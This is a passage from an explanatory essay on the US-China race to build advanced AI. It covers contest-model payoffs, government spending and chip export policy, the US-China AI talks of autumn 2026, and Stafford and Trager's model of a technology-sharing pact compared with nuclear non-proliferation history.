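If the laggard overestimates what it would lose, both sides are hurt, the leader more than the laggard. If it underestimates the loss, its payoff in the lottery contest is 5 lower than if it were well informed. In the all-pay auction its payoff is 12 higher, because the leader also reduces its effort and the laggard's extra effort would only have cancelled out the leader's.

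The United States made the first mistake in the late 1950s, when many politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. The German army made something like the second mistake in 1942, when it had little fear that an enemy would build an atomic bomb first.

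### American statements and American money

American officials often describe AI as a race that the country must win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls winning "imperative", and a congressional commission that in 2024 proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In November 2026 President Trump said the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a name for the whole technology.)

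Some of this language came from companies that gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea that China's progress threatens American democracy. The investor Marc Andreessen made that argument in an essay against safety regulation, and OpenAI used the race with China to argue against copyright rules. An executive may sincerely believe in a threat that also helps the business. Alexandr Wang, who had promoted the race for years, published an essay in November 2026 warning that people could lose control of superintelligence.

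Companies do most of the spending, so it is weak evidence of what the American government fears. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 alone is nearly four times the $53 billion that Congress set aside for the American chip industry in 2022.

The government's export policy may be more revealing. Its restrictions on advanced chips cost American companies sales, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. But it still lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government convinced that losing the race would end American democracy would probably not let its rival buy any chips useful for AI. The policy makes more sense if officials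 mainly want to preserve a commercial and military lead.

### Backwardness and self-reliance in China

Chinese leaders also speak of existential loss. Officials often sum up the century before 1949, when foreign powers repeatedly invaded China, with the phrase "backwardness invites beatings." Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in November 2012, two weeks after becoming party leader. Stalin used the same idea in 1931 to justify rapid industrialisation.

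Chinese leaders usually conclude that China should become self-reliant. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China should recognise its gaps in AI and redouble its efforts, and called for an independent supply of chips and basic software. A country can pursue self-reliance without trying to be the first to build AGI.

The next table compares some government programmes with a single year of the same government's spending.

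| Programme | Size | Share of one year's spending |
|---|---|---|
| China's third chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan, over many years | 1.2% |
| China's national AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan, over many years | 0.2% |
| South Korea's proposed AI budget for 2026 | 10.1 trillion won, in one year | 1.4% |
| India's national AI programme (2024) | 104 billion rupees, over five years | 0.2% |

China's atomic bomb programme cost the equivalent of 3 or 4 percent a year for ten years. The two Chinese funds are far smaller by that measure, and most of their money is for chips. Local governments, state banks and the army also pay for AI, and Chinese companies spend heavily on it themselves. Still, these figures don't show sacrifices like those of 1961.

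### Middle powers and their three options

South Korea comes closest to a national effort. In August 2025 it chose five teams of companies to compete in building a Korean AI model, with the government supplying chips. India subsidises computing power for local developers on a much smaller scale.

Britain has relied on its alliance with the United States. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025, and American companies promised to build data centres in Britain. The United Arab Emirates has its own models but runs them largely on American chips, which it can buy only with American permission.

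No middle power seems to be trying to come first. South Korea's spending makes sense as an attempt to build a model that is good enough and that no foreign supplier can switch off. India's budget suggests either that its government does not see dependence as an emergency or that it expects to get by with open-weight models. Few of these governments have said what they think would happen to them if the United States or China came to dominate the other.

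### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". In the article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argued that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while American companies pursue superintelligence.

Some later events support him. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably take every good chip it could get. But China may also worry about hidden controls in American chips, or its companies may be getting better chips from smugglers.

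In December 2026 several prominent Chinese experts rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for more caution, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered more than anything else. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

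These were experts' opinions, and Gao and Gong were defending economic development, a different aim from beating the United States to AGI. Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. So Chinese companies are in the race, even if the state has not organised itself around winning it.

Public evidence cannot rule out a secret programme like the Soviet atomic one, which surprised American analysts. An AGI project would need huge amounts of electricity and chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory, but a government could run the project in data centres it had built for other purposes.

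If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American policy rests partly on a mistaken fear that China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the argument for racing assumes that someone else is racing or soon will be. They add that a country can influence whether its rivals race. Chip restrictions and talk of victory give China more reason to fear an American lead, so China could start racing even if it was not doing so in 2025.

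### The talks of autumn 2026

Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

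The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the United States would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, set out an agenda for the November AI talks in which the two sides would define serious risks, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and involve more countries.

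Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits. It adds that Xi and President Biden made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

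UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would be held on 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

This does little to change what either side would lose by coming second. The talks concern accidents, which would hurt both countries. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

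### What a leader could offer

A leader could try to make second place less frightening by promising to share the wealth that AI brings, guaranteeing its rival's security, or accepting limits on its own systems. If the rival believed these commitments, both sides could spend less on the race.

Suppose the laggard faces a penalty of 60 for losing, and a binding agreement makes the leader pay the laggard 20 if the leader wins. Each side's stake falls from 100 to 80. In the all-pay auction, average effort drops from 50 to 40 each. The laggard's payoff improves from −60 to −40, while the leader's stays at zero because its savings on effort cover its expected payment. In the lottery contest, the leader ends up 5 worse off. But a rich winner may be able to give help that is worth more to the loser than it costs the winner. If a payment of 10 were worth 20 to the laggard, the leader would gain 10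 in the all-pay auction.

A security guarantee could require the winner to give up even less, since a winner that never meant to dominate anyone loses nothing by promising not to. The guarantee can help even if the laggard doesn't fully trust it. If the laggard thinks there is an even chance that the leader will keep its word, its expected penalty falls from 60 to 30, and the leader's payoff rises from 0 to 30 in the all-pay auction and from 25 to 35 in the lottery contest.

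### A pact to share technology

In their draft paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when two rivals would keep a bargain that nobody can enforce. The leader shares some of its technology, and in return the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful kind of AI.

In each period of the model, either state can do research at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery, but it can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough, called transformative AI. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. Once one state makes the breakthrough, the winner gains something in every later period and the loser suffers a penalty, whether or not it was still competing.

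Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives its rival one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. It does not share the breakthrough itself. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to acting as they would without one, which may mean racing until one of them wins.

In one example, research succeeds 40 percent of the time and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Discounted by 5 percent per period, the gain totals 20 and the loss 80 at the time of the breakthrough, so the stake, the difference between winning and losing, is 100.

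| Leader's advantage, in discoveries | Would the laggard keep the pact? | Would the leader? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it is too likely to win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, research progresses quickly, each discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes are high. A laggard far enough behind gives up without a pact if ordinary discoveries are worth little, and the pact doesn't hold at any gap if they are worth too much. With other values, the pact can hold over a range of gaps, and a leader may share with even a hopeless laggard to avoid the accidents the laggard's research would cause.

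A larger penalty for losing can help sustain the pact. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts the pact however far behind it is, but the leader always refuses to share. The leader has less to fear from being overtaken, so it has less reason to keep the laggard out of the race.

The laggard gets useful technology while the pact lasts, but it still suffers the full penalty when the leader makes the breakthrough. It accepts partly because the breakthrough is 25 periods away on average in the example. If governments thought the breakthrough was close, a pact like this would be much harder to keep.

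Both sides also have to agree on the size of the gap. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the true gap is 2, but the leader thinks it is 3 and the laggard thinks it is 1, both would refuse a pact that would have suited them.

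### Why a dominant state's promise is weak

After the breakthrough, the laggard in this model cannot punish the leader for breaking a promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise not to dominate is least credible from a state whose lead is large enough to dominate, because that lead also prevents the victim from retaliating.

Suppose a state would gain 50 by dominating its rival, but the rival could do 80 of damage in return. The state then has good reason to keep a promise not to try. If better AI later reduces the possible damage to 10, the state would gain by breaking that promise, even if it was sincere when it made it, and its next government may never have been sincere about it.

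Ukraine is a discouraging example. Stafford and Trager list it among the countries that gave up the bomb partly because of civilian nuclear assistance. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

A laggard that expects this may try to act while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if a state on its way to AGI cannot credibly commit to not dominating its adversaries.

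### Inspections, instalments and shared ownership

Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use. These checks would show a laggard whether the leader was breaking an agreement, but they would be useful only while the laggard could still respond.

Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive without perfect monitoring under some conditions. This holds both in a version of their model where the laggard can do research in secret and in one where it cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery. In the second version, the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule, but the pact can collapse after a run of bad luck because the laggard cannot tell a leader with nothing left to share from one that is cheating. Checking a promise about human control of weapons would be harder, since the same drone could wait for an order or act alone depending on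 its software.

Gradual transfers reduce the loss from each broken promise. Sharing technology also has an advantage over sharing money, because the laggard keeps the ability to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. If the laggard takes cash and stops research instead, it falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal or resume racing early.

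The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that states can make such a bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading the bomb. Other countries, some capable of building one within a decade, insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the final treaty promised it. Only nine states have the bomb today. But alliances also helped prevent its spread, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. The risk would be greater with AI, because the chips and methods that produce a useful assistant can also produce a more dangerous system.

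A leader can also deliberately leave its rival able to retaliate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. A similar agreement for AI might ban work on finding submarines or disabling nuclear command systems. The rival would then rely on its own weapons instead of the leader's goodwill. But the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002, and inspectors could easily miss research on finding submarines because it is done in software.

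Joint ownership would go further by removing second place. Two states could own the most powerful system together, with the chips in several countries and a rule that nobody can run it without both governments' approval. Each would still worry that the other might seize the chips on its own territory or copy the system, so neither could safely give up its other defences.

The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear materials and plants under an international authority, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. The two governments never agreed on the order, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.
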